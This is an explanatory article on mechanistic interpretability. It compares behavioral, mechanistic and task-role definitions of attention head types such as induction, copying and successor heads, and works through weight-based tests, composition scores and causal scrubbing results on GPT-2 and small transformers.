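# Behavioral and mechanistic definitions of attention head types

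## How an attention head works and the ways to define its type

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, that carries information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because of its modest size, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations trained networks perform, have sorted some heads into types such as "induction heads", "copying heads" and "name-mover heads".

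Researchers define attention head types in different ways. Some name a head for what it does on chosen inputs, some for how its weights produce that effect, and some for its role when the model solves a particular task. Two groups can therefore argue about "induction heads" while referring to different sets of heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which compares two head types as explanations of how models learn from their prompts, concludes that "the choice of definitions may lead to different conclusions". Understanding why the definitions can pick out different heads requires knowing what a head computes.

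### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each token's position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back. A layer has an attention part, made up of heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating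 them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Every component adds to the residual stream and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are a sum with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers can use it to measure how much a single head added to the logit of a single word. Models rescale the stream before each layer reads it and again before the unembedding, so the terms add up exactly only if the scale is held fixed.

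### What one head computes

The description of a head that later work leans on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Write the stream at position *i* as a row vector $x_i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the stream at every position *j* up to and including *i* by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query and a key gives a score for that pair of positions. Softmax across the scores gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

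$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The two matrices only act as a product, so one can treat them as a single matrix, called the QK circuit. It determines which positions the head attends to, meaning which get a large weight.

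A pair of further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, settles what the head writes. The head multiplies the stream at each position by $W_V$, takes the average according to the attention weights, and uses $W_O$ to map the result back to the size of the stream. These two also collapse into one, the OV circuit:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

Multiplying the output by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives its direct effect on the logits. If $x_j$ is just a token's embedding, the product of the embedding matrix, $W_{OV}$ and $W_U$ is a lookup table with a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each token the model might predict. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

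Every head uses both circuits at once, but Elhage and colleagues justify studying them separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record every head's attention weights, then running it again with those weights instead of computing new ones. In a transformer without MLPs, the kind they analyzed, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the only nonlinearity is in computing the attention weights. Given the weight on a position, the effect of attending there depends only on what the residual stream at that position contains.

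### The sequence A B C A

Suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens, A, B and C. The model receives A B C A and must predict the next token. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the residual stream at each position still carries its token's embedding in a form that the OV circuit reads.

Suppose the QK circuit, working from the last A, gives the four positions scores of 0, 2.83, 0 and 0 (after the division by the square root). Exponentiating gives 1, 17, 1 and 1, with a sum of 20, so the attention row is 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. Suppose also that the OV circuit copies: full attention to a token would add 4 to that token's own logit and take 1 off each of the other two. The head's contribution to the logit of B is then

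0.05 × (−1) + 0.85 × 4 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−1) = 3.25

The same sum gives −0.5 for A and −0.75 for C. If no other component contributed, softmax would give B a probability of about 0.96.

A head that does this is behaving as an induction head. It attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's logit. A duplicate-token head would attend to the earlier copy itself, the first A. A previous-token head would attend to C, the token just before the current one. The arithmetic below uses the same copying OV circuit in all three cases.

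| Head | Weight on first A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on last A | Added to logit of A | Added to logit of B | Added to logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 3.25 | −0.75 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Previous-token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 3.25 |

Duplicate-token and previous-token heads need not copy anything to the logits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that the model's duplicate-token heads write the position of the earlier copy into the residual stream. The previous-token heads in the same study write information about the preceding token, which later heads read. So the names "duplicate-token head" and "previous-token head" specify only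 where a head attends, while "copying head" specifies only what it writes. "Induction head" specifies both, which is one reason it has been harder to define.

It also sets a condition that no head can meet by itself. For the last A to match the position of B, the key at that position has to encode that the previous token was A, and the embedding of B doesn't contain that information. A head in an earlier layer has to supply it, so induction heads cannot occur in the first layer.

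### What an attention pattern leaves open

The row 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 shows what the QK circuit did on one input, and several kinds of head would produce it. An induction head would, but so would a head that always attends two positions back, because B is there. A head whose weights favor tokens that often follow A in the training text would also produce it if B is one of those tokens. That head would attend to B whether or not B had followed A in this sequence.

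Other inputs distinguish the rules. On A B C D A, the two-back head attends to C while the others still attend to B. On A C B A, the induction head attends to C, while the head that relies on training statistics still attends to B. Elhage and colleagues did not often see heads that attend two back, but heads that rely on training statistics were common. Most heads in their one-layer models used much of their capacity to copy tokens that could plausibly come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested for induction on random tokens because training statistics are no help there.

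Even if the tests single out the induction rule, they don't determine the mechanism behind it. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, an earlier previous-token head writes the identity of A into the residual stream at B's position, and the induction head's key uses it. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of another mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of A and copies its position to the current token, and the induction head's query shifts that position forward by one. Either mechanism can produce an attention weight of 0.85 on B.

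The induction rule can allow more than one candidate. In A B C A, only B has followed A, but in A B A C A, both B and C have. In *Not induction heads created equal*, Saanum (2025) studied such cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, and found that some induction heads prefer the latest candidate and others the earliest, while some also take into account what came before the earlier copies of the current token. A test with only one candidate would give all of these heads the same label.

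Attention weights can also overstate how much information a head moves. They have to sum to 1, so a head that finds no match must still attend to something, and the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector at that token is small, so a weight of 0.85 there moves almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot attention weights scaled by the size of the vector that the head moves.

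### Behavior, mechanism and role

A behavioral definition classifies a head by its measured attention or output on given inputs. A mechanistic definition classifies it by how its weights and its connections to other components produce that behavior. For example, a behavioral test for an induction head is whether it attends to B and raises the logit of B on the sequence A B C A. A mechanistic test is whether it has a copying OV circuit and a QK circuit that matches the current token against the output of a previous-token head.

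In this literature, "behavior" means what an attention head does, whereas in most other writing on AI it means what the whole model outputs. The two can conflict. On the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet two of its heads lower the right name's score relative to the wrong one's. A model can also complete A B C A with B when the head under study contributes nothing, because other heads produce the prediction.

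Behavioral definitions are easy to check. A researcher runs the model on the chosen inputs and measures the heads' behavior, without first needing a theory of the weights. Even a researcher who is wrong about the mechanism can list the right heads. These definitions also suit questions that are only about behavior, such as which heads raise the logit of B on a given set of sequences. However, heads that look identical on the test inputs may behave differently on others, as with A B C D A.

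A mechanistic definition helps us predict what a head will do on inputs nobody has tested. Suppose an induction head attends to B in the sequence A B … A because a previous-token head put the identity of A into the key at B's position. We can then predict what the induction head will do on new sequences, and that disabling the previous-token head will break it. Heads that share a mechanism are also more likely to form a real category than heads that happen to agree on one test. But a mechanism is much harder to establish than a behavior, and a mistaken account of it will put the wrong heads in the class.

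Claims about the effect of disabling a head rely on ablation, which means deleting or replacing a component's output while the model runs and measuring how much worse the model does. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, or its output on a single other input. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results in practice.

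Their study also set the pattern for the task-role definition, which classifies a head by the part it plays in how the model solves one task. This definition is neither purely behavioral nor fully mechanistic. In the task, which they called indirect object identification, the model must supply the missing last word, "Mary", for an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 heads that account for most of the model's ability to do this and sorted them into seven classes. Name-mover heads, for example, copy the right name to the output, while "S-inhibition heads" lower the name-movers' attention to the subject, John. The label "S-inhibition" hardly makes sense for text without a repeated subject. Interventions on the model support these roles as causal claims, but only for sentences built on the study's 15 templates.

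A head can satisfy a behavioral definition and still have a surprising role. Two heads in that circuit attend and copy on repeated random tokens as induction heads should. In the name task, however, their output mainly gives other heads the position of the first "John", rather than predicting that the words after it will repeat.

Writers sometimes mix behavioral and mechanistic definitions, even within a single text. Ferrando and colleagues divide the known head types into those with readable attention patterns, such as previous-token and duplicate-token heads, and those with interpretable QK and OV circuits, such as copying and induction heads. This defines previous-token heads by behavior and induction heads by mechanism. Olsson and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2021 paper, acknowledge that it was vague about what counted as an induction head. They had found "a cluster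 of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and named the heads in the cluster. In their own study of larger models, they defined the heads by behavior, because reading a mechanism off the weights is much more complicated when a model has MLPs. They treated the claim that these heads also share the mechanism as separate, and set out to demonstrate it only for small models.

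## Definitions read from the weights

Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. In such small models, a researcher can read a head's effects directly from a lookup table computed from its weights, without running the model on any text. They developed such tests for copying heads and induction heads. Later researchers extended the method to other types, such as heads that count upward or map countries to their capitals.

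### Copying and eigenvalues

For a head in a one-layer model, the table from attended tokens to logits is

$$M = W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so their product is unembedding times OV times embedding. This swaps the table's rows and columns but does not change its eigenvalues.

The table predicts behavior nobody thought to test. Because the QK and OV circuits work separately, a single head can't adjust its output independently for each three-token combination. If it raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading through the largest entries.

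A copying head should have large positive numbers on the diagonal of *M*, since those entries are each token's effect on its own logit. But *M* is too large to read entry by entry, and some copying appears off the diagonal. For example, tokenizers often store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph", which involves the entry for " Ralph" and "alph" rather than a diagonal one.

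Elhage and colleagues summarized the table *M* by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of *M* is a weighted mix of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the tokens in the mix raises the logits of the same mix. The mix could be as narrow as one word in its various capitalizations or as broad as all plural words. Most eigenvectors have entries of both signs, so it is often better to think of two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. With a positive eigenvalue, attending to tokens in one group raises that group's logits and lowers the other's.

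The invented copying circuit from the A B C A example adds 4 to the attended token's own logit and subtracts 1 from each of the other two. Its eigenvalues are 5, 5 and 2. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex, so a head is unlikely to have nearly all positive eigenvalues by chance.

The calculation also takes little compute. Everything a head moves has to pass through its value vector, which has 64 numbers in most of these models, so a table with 50,000 rows has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and these can be computed from a 64-by-64 matrix. Dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values gives one number per head, which is 1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive and near 0 for a typical random matrix. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying heads, which matched what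 Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables directly.

They warned, though, that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trace (the sum of the diagonal) is 4 and the determinant is 3, so the eigenvalues solve λ² − 4λ + 3 = 0 and are 1 and 3. Both are positive, so the summary number is 1, its maximum. Yet the head promotes the second token whichever one it attends to. Attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second's by 4. If the two tokens started with equal logits, the first one's probability would drop from 0.5 to below 0.01.

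The problem is that the eigenvectors are not at right angles. They are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −2), with eigenvalue 3, and they point in nearly the same direction. The first token, (1, 0), equals 2(1, −1) − (1, −2). Multiplying by the table leaves the first term unchanged and triples the second, which gives (2, −2) − (3, −6) = (−1, 4).

Positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average, because the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal. Here 1 + 3 = −1 + 5, so the mean effect of a token on its own logit is +2. Elhage and colleagues also considered looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, perhaps allowing it to come anywhere in the top few. On the matrix above, the second token would pass both tests and the first would fail both. They kept the eigenvalue statistic as a working definition because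 it agreed with their inspection, though they thought none of the candidates fully robust. In slightly larger models they also saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Whether that counts as copying depends on the definition, and later papers have used several.

### Induction as a link between two heads

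In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a residual stream that already includes the output of the first layer's heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for one head to feed another, depending on whether its output enters the later head's queries, keys or values (Q-, K- and V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. Elhage and colleagues' account of induction heads relies on K-composition.

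On the sequence A B C A, it goes like this.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and writes what it finds into the current position. The stream at B now carries "the token before me was A", the stream at C carries the same about B, and the stream at the last A carries it about C.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from that added information and its query from the current token, A.
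3. The query matches the key at B, and only that key, so the head attends to B and copies it.

The algebra shows which part of the weights does the work. Write $e_a$ for the embedding of token *a* and $t_j$ for the token at position *j*, and suppose the previous-token head puts all its attention one position back. The stream at position *j* is then $x_j = e_{t_j} + e_{t_{j-1}} W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}$. The attention score from the current token $t_i$, before scaling, splits in two:

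$$e_{t_i} W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = e_{t_i} W_{QK}\, e_{t_j}^{\top} + e_{t_i} W_{QK} \left(W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\right)^{\top} e_{t_{j-1}}^{\top}$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at *j*. The second, which K-composition creates, compares it with the token *before* *j*. (First-layer heads also feed the query, which adds two more terms not needed here.) Putting the embedding matrix on both sides of the second term gives another table with a row and a column for each vocabulary token. For an induction head, the diagonal entries, where the two tokens are the same, should be large, which makes the table a "matching" matrix in the same sense that *M* was a copying matrix.

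An induction head that relies on K-composition must have an OV table that copies tokens and a K-composition table that matches identical tokens. The eigenvalue statistic can test both conditions. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive its QK and OV eigenvalues were, and all the induction heads landed in the extreme corner where both measures were high.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" addresses the worry that this was circular, since the heads were first picked out for their unusually strong K-composition. It argues that the strength of K-composition doesn't determine its sign, because a head can read a great deal from a previous-token head and use it to avoid matches. K-composition also gives no reason for the OV tables to be positive. The argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but the sample was a handful of heads in one small model. Other researchers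 have since tested the mechanism by intervention, using causal scrubbing.

The definition is also partly behavioral, because it requires a previous-token head upstream, and the group identified that head from its attention pattern. The head attended mostly to the previous token, but also, to a lesser extent, to the present token and the token two positions back.

Elhage and colleagues call the two-head circuit the "minimal way" to make an induction head. In other two-layer models, they saw an additional head that attends a bit further back. Suppose the text contains X A B and later X A. A previous-token head can supply the second X to the query at the last A, while a head that attends two tokens back supplies the first X to the key at B. The induction head can then match on X as well as on A. It fits the behavioral description, but a test that measures only the single-token matching term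 could underrate it.

Some models, including GPT-2, add a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start. This allows a different mechanism, in which the induction head's query shifts the position of the first A forward by one. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this mechanism in GPT-2. If the embeddings are sinusoidal, position *p* appears as pairs such as (cos ω*p*, sin ω*p*), and the QK matrix can shift *p* to *p* + 1 by rotating each pair by its angle ω.

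This route uses Q-composition and needs no previous-token head. It wasn't available in the models of Elhage and colleagues, which added position information only when computing queries and keys, so that information never entered the residual stream. Rotary position embeddings, which are widely used and rotate the queries and keys, also keep it out. A definition that requires K-composition with a previous-token head would therefore suit some architectures, but in GPT-2 it could exclude heads that do exactly what induction heads do.

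### Scoring how strongly two heads connect

To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues needed a number for each pair. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 they used

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,(W_{OV}^{(1)})^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}$$

The double bars are the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes in directions that the later head uses to build its keys. Even unrelated matrices score above zero, so the average score for random matrices of the same shapes was subtracted. In the published diagram, the only significant composition in the two-layer model was K-composition with one first-layer head, the previous-token head.

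That diagram was wrong. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later posted a correction explaining that it had been affected by a bug in their linear algebra library, which reordered the matrices in a product to save time. AB and BA have the same eigenvalues and trace, but their Frobenius norms can differ. For example, if A is a 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and B is one with a 1 in the top right and zeros elsewhere, then AB has norm 1 and BA has norm 0.

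The faulty number happened to measure how much an induction head builds its query from the subspace that the previous-token head moves data into. Induction heads should do this, so the bug made them stand out and filtered out other kinds of composition. Partly because of this error, the original diagram showed only the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head matters as much as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

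Another objection, raised in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), is that the score gives extra weight to the directions in which the matrices stretch their input most. Suppose one head writes in two directions and a later head reads in two directions, each with strengths 10 and 1, and the heads share exactly one direction. The score is 100/101, or 0.99, if the shared direction is the strong one for both heads, but 1/101, or 0.01, if it is the weak one for both.

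Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, ignores the strengths. It measures the angles between the subspace to which the earlier head writes and the subspace from which the later head reads, and adds up the squared cosines:

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{d_h} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

In the example, the score is 1 either way, which is the number of shared dimensions. In GPT-2 small, where heads have 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, the score can range from 0 to 64 and would be about 5.3 for two random subspaces.

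A direction's strength in the weights indicates its strength in use only if inputs are spread equally across all directions, and Yamagiwa and colleagues note that real activations aren't. This weakens the case for the older score, which counts directions with a stronger signal more heavily.

A comparison of the Projection Kernel and the composition score used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and covered the top two previous-token heads and the top two induction heads. The Projection Kernel was high for the links from both previous-token heads to the top induction head and low for every other pair. The composition score was high for only one of those links and relatively high for many other pairs. The Projection Kernel separates the pairs more clearly, but it shows no strong link from either previous-token head to the second induction head.

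GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. The two measures rank the full set similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among the pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the ones researchers would examine, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the usefulness of the two rankings by measuring how well each surfaced 36 labelled heads. Most of these heads came from the name-completion study of Wang and colleagues, and some came from Yamagiwa and colleagues' own relabelling. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the results.

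| Measure | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

For V-composition, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity did better than either, scoring 0.409 and 0.428. The benchmark is also biased toward one task, which supplies most of its labels, so a measure gets no credit for finding real connections used in other tasks. The Projection Kernel missed some links that the task study had established, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads.

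Both scores are unsigned, and neither is enough to identify a head's type. A high value means that one head can read what another writes, but it doesn't show whether the reading head uses that information to attend to matches or avoid them. The eigenvalue test of induction heads therefore needs the K-composition term itself.

### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads whose OV circuit maps a token to the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2", rather than to itself, as in copying. They used the lookup table much as before, but passed each token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying by $W_{OV}$. They call this the "effective OV circuit".

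The test set covered eight kinds of sequence: the numerals 1 to 200, number words, ordinals like "first", days, months, the abbreviations of both, and letters. A head succeeds on a token if the token's successor has a higher value in the table than any other member of the same sequence. A successor head is one that succeeds on more than half of the tokens. By this definition, successor heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

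The test for successor heads is easier to pass than the name suggests. "Tuesday" has to score higher than the other six days, but not higher than unrelated words such as "table". Numerals make up about two thirds of the tokens on the printed list, so a head that incremented only numerals could qualify. The test also leaves out the QK circuit, so a head that could turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but never attended to days would still count as a successor head.

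Gould and colleagues call the result of this test "behavioral evidence", although they computed it from weights. I think that description is right, because the table records what the OV circuit would do with each token, and two heads could have similar tables for different reasons.

To explain how the incrementing works, "Successor Heads" examines the inputs to head 0 of layer 12 (L12H0) in Pythia-1.4B. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations into a few recognizable components, to the output of the first MLP. Ten of the components track a number's last digit. The one for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February" and "second".

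Swapping these components changes what the head predicts. For example, subtracting the component for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the one for 7 should make the head favor "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked 89% of the time for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller. The head's OV circuit generally favors larger numbers, a bias the ten components don't account for. The swaps also failed for days and letters.

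The same head also does things on ordinary text that the succession test could not have revealed. Across the passages where it improved the model's predictions, succession accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement, and in others the head completed acronyms.

### Inferring many functions from one table

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, generalized the procedure to any function that can be written as token pairs. They collected pairs for 20 relations, including copying, country to capital, verb to past tense and English to French. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs (*s*, *t*) for which *t*'s entry is among the *k* highest in row *s* of the table. They set *k* to 1 for copying and 10 for the other relations in most models, and to 3 and 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head "implements"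 a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose after comparing real heads with randomly initialized ones.

The first experiment tested whether the weight-based scores match what heads do when the model runs. It used prompts such as "This is a document about England" in six models and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, with each head's attention restricted to the input word ("England" in this example), the correlation between the weight-based score and the score measured during the run was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. It was weaker for a few, at 0.46 for products by company and 0.44 for works to locations. With normal attention, the correlation for "word to last letter" fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

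In the other experiment, an ablation, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero and measured the model's accuracy on questions that require that relation. In Pythia 12B, accuracy at naming capitals fell from 0.97 to 0.00, compared with 0.95 when they removed the same number of random heads. Copying accuracy fell less, from 1.00 to 0.68. Accuracy on unrelated tasks went from 0.89 to 0.90. Because they removed up to 150 heads at a time, the result is much stronger evidence for the list as a whole than for any single head on it.

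Elhelo and Geva's method recovered all the name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small, along with the heads that lower the right name's score, which appear when one looks at the lowest entries in a row instead of the highest. It also found 25 more heads in GPT-2 small, and 46 in GPT-2 medium, that perform similar operations and that no earlier analysis had recognized. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may work in related tasks. Their OV circuits can copy a name, but whether they do depends on where the heads attend.

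The number of heads in a type also depends heavily on the threshold. For any given relation, the scores in these models are spread over a range, and no small group of heads scores far above the rest. A 15% cutoff produces a long list, and a 50% cutoff, like the one for successor heads, would produce a shorter one. Heads often qualify for several relations. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the classified heads implemented relations from more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, linguistic, factual and translation), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

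To find functions outside their list of 20 relations, Elhelo and Geva also ran the procedure in reverse on 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For each head, they found the 30 tokens that its OV matrix amplifies most relative to their original size, took the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, and in 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. Human judges agreed with it about whether a pattern was present 80% of the time. One head mapped periods of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year, a function that a predefined list would probably omit.

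### MLP layers and depth

All these tables assume that a head reads something close to a token's embedding and that its output goes more or less directly to the logits. Both assumptions hold by construction in a one-layer model without MLPs, but neither holds in larger models.

MLPs are the bigger problem. Elhage and colleagues could multiply a path through the model into a single table because, with attention weights held fixed, every step in it was linear. An MLP is nonlinear, so its output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each input, and a path through it cannot be multiplied into a single table. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so less than a third of the model can be analyzed without them.

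Passing the embeddings through the first MLP, as Gould and colleagues did, partly solves the problem. Each token's embedding is fixed, so one can run the MLP once for each vocabulary entry and record the outputs. In later layers, the residual stream at each position also depends on the surrounding text, which makes the possible inputs too numerous to tabulate. Elhelo and Geva found some reassuring evidence when they tested names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, which have no single embedding. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the weight-based score predicted the head's output about as well as before, or better.

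Multi-layer models add a difficulty because heads also act through later heads. The previous-token head in the induction circuit matters because it changes a later head's keys, so a table of its direct effects on the logits would not reveal its role. Elhelo and Geva classified few heads in early layers, and they suggest that those layers compute features for later layers to use, and that these features can't be translated into vocabulary items.

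The number of possible routes also grows quickly. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues showed by ablation that chains of V-composition contributed little, and set them aside. They expected such chains to matter more in larger models.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value matrices, so some of a head's weights are not unique to it. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group in the Llama-3.1 models often implement the same relations. The Projection Kernel gives such heads identical scores wherever it compares keys or values. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested no model above a billion parameters, and they caution that their method may not carry over directly to models with grouped-query attention.

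## Tests of the induction mechanism by intervention

A table computed from the weights shows what two heads could do together. To test whether they do it on actual text, researchers run the model, change what passes between its components, and check whether the predictions get worse. These tests support the link from a previous-token head to an induction head, but they also show that induction heads rely on much more than that link.

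### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced one way to run such tests. Any explanation of a model's behavior implies that some of the model's internal signals don't matter. Causal scrubbing replaces those signals with the ones the model computes on a different, randomly chosen text. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should be about as good as before.

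Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, applied the method to a model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers chose heads by eye, based on their behavior, and then tested whether the induction mechanism fitted them. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", two second-layer heads attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. One first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token, though it sometimes attended to the current token or the marker at the start of the text.

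The researchers then chose text on which induction ought to help. They kept only the positions where the current token was one after which, on average, a simple induction rule beats word-pair statistics. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in any particular passage. On these positions the model's loss (the negative log of the probability it gives the actual next token, so lower is better) was 0.160. When the two induction heads' outputs came from a random other text, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is what the two heads contribute, and Redwood scored each explanation by how much of the gap it closed:

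$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

In the two-head account, queries come from the current token's embedding, keys from the previous-token head and values from the attended token's embedding. To test the claim about keys, Redwood computed the previous-token head's contribution from the real text and all other inputs to the keys from the random text. Within that head, they took only the token one position back from the real text and computed the attention weights from the random text.

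Scrubbing the values alone recovered 90% of the loss, the keys alone 79%, and the queries alone 51%. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Redwood had asked some of the researchers behind the Olsson study to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly in the right range.

The explanation did worst on the queries because several other first-layer heads attend heavily to the current token. Each of them adds a transformed version of that token to the residual stream, and the induction heads apparently learned to read the sum. Redwood gradually loosened the explanation to allow for this and for other signals.

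| Signals the explanation allows the induction heads to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also every first-layer head's typical attention to the current token (and, for keys, the previous one) | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the token two positions back, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
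| Also the real attention patterns of the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the row above, but with those three heads treated as attending only to the current token, and the previous-token head as attending in its typical way | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also a rule for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or a quotation mark | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

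The rise from 62% to 76% is the evidence for matching on longer prefixes. For example, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so a head could match on both " D" and "urs" before predicting "ley". Redwood tried several sets of positions, and the last three tokens were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the gain. The token two back therefore matters, but this result doesn't show how the heads use it. They might match on two tokens, as Elhage and colleagues had seen in other small models, or they might use the extra token to decide when to do induction.

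### What loss recovered measures

A low score means that at least one signal the explanation left out affects the predictions. A high score is harder to interpret, because an explanation can score higher by ruling out less, and one that ruled out nothing would score 100%. Redwood preferred the explanation that recovered 86% to the one that recovered 91% because the former was more specific about what the first layer does.

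Loss recovered is also not a true percentage, since it can exceed 100% if the replaced signals were hurting the model, and it can fall below zero. The 35% does not mean the two-head circuit makes up 35% of the mechanism. Replacing a signal with one from another text removes information and also inserts wrong information. For example, if the previous-token head attended elsewhere in the random text, the scrubbed model loses the match at that position even though the head would have worked on the real text.

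Each joint score in the table is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the two-head account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, against the measured 0.35, and the other rows agree to within two points. This is roughly what one would expect if errors in the queries, keys and values lowered the score independently. On that reading, most of the shortfall comes from the queries, and the link that defines the circuit, from the previous-token head to the keys, is fairly well supported.

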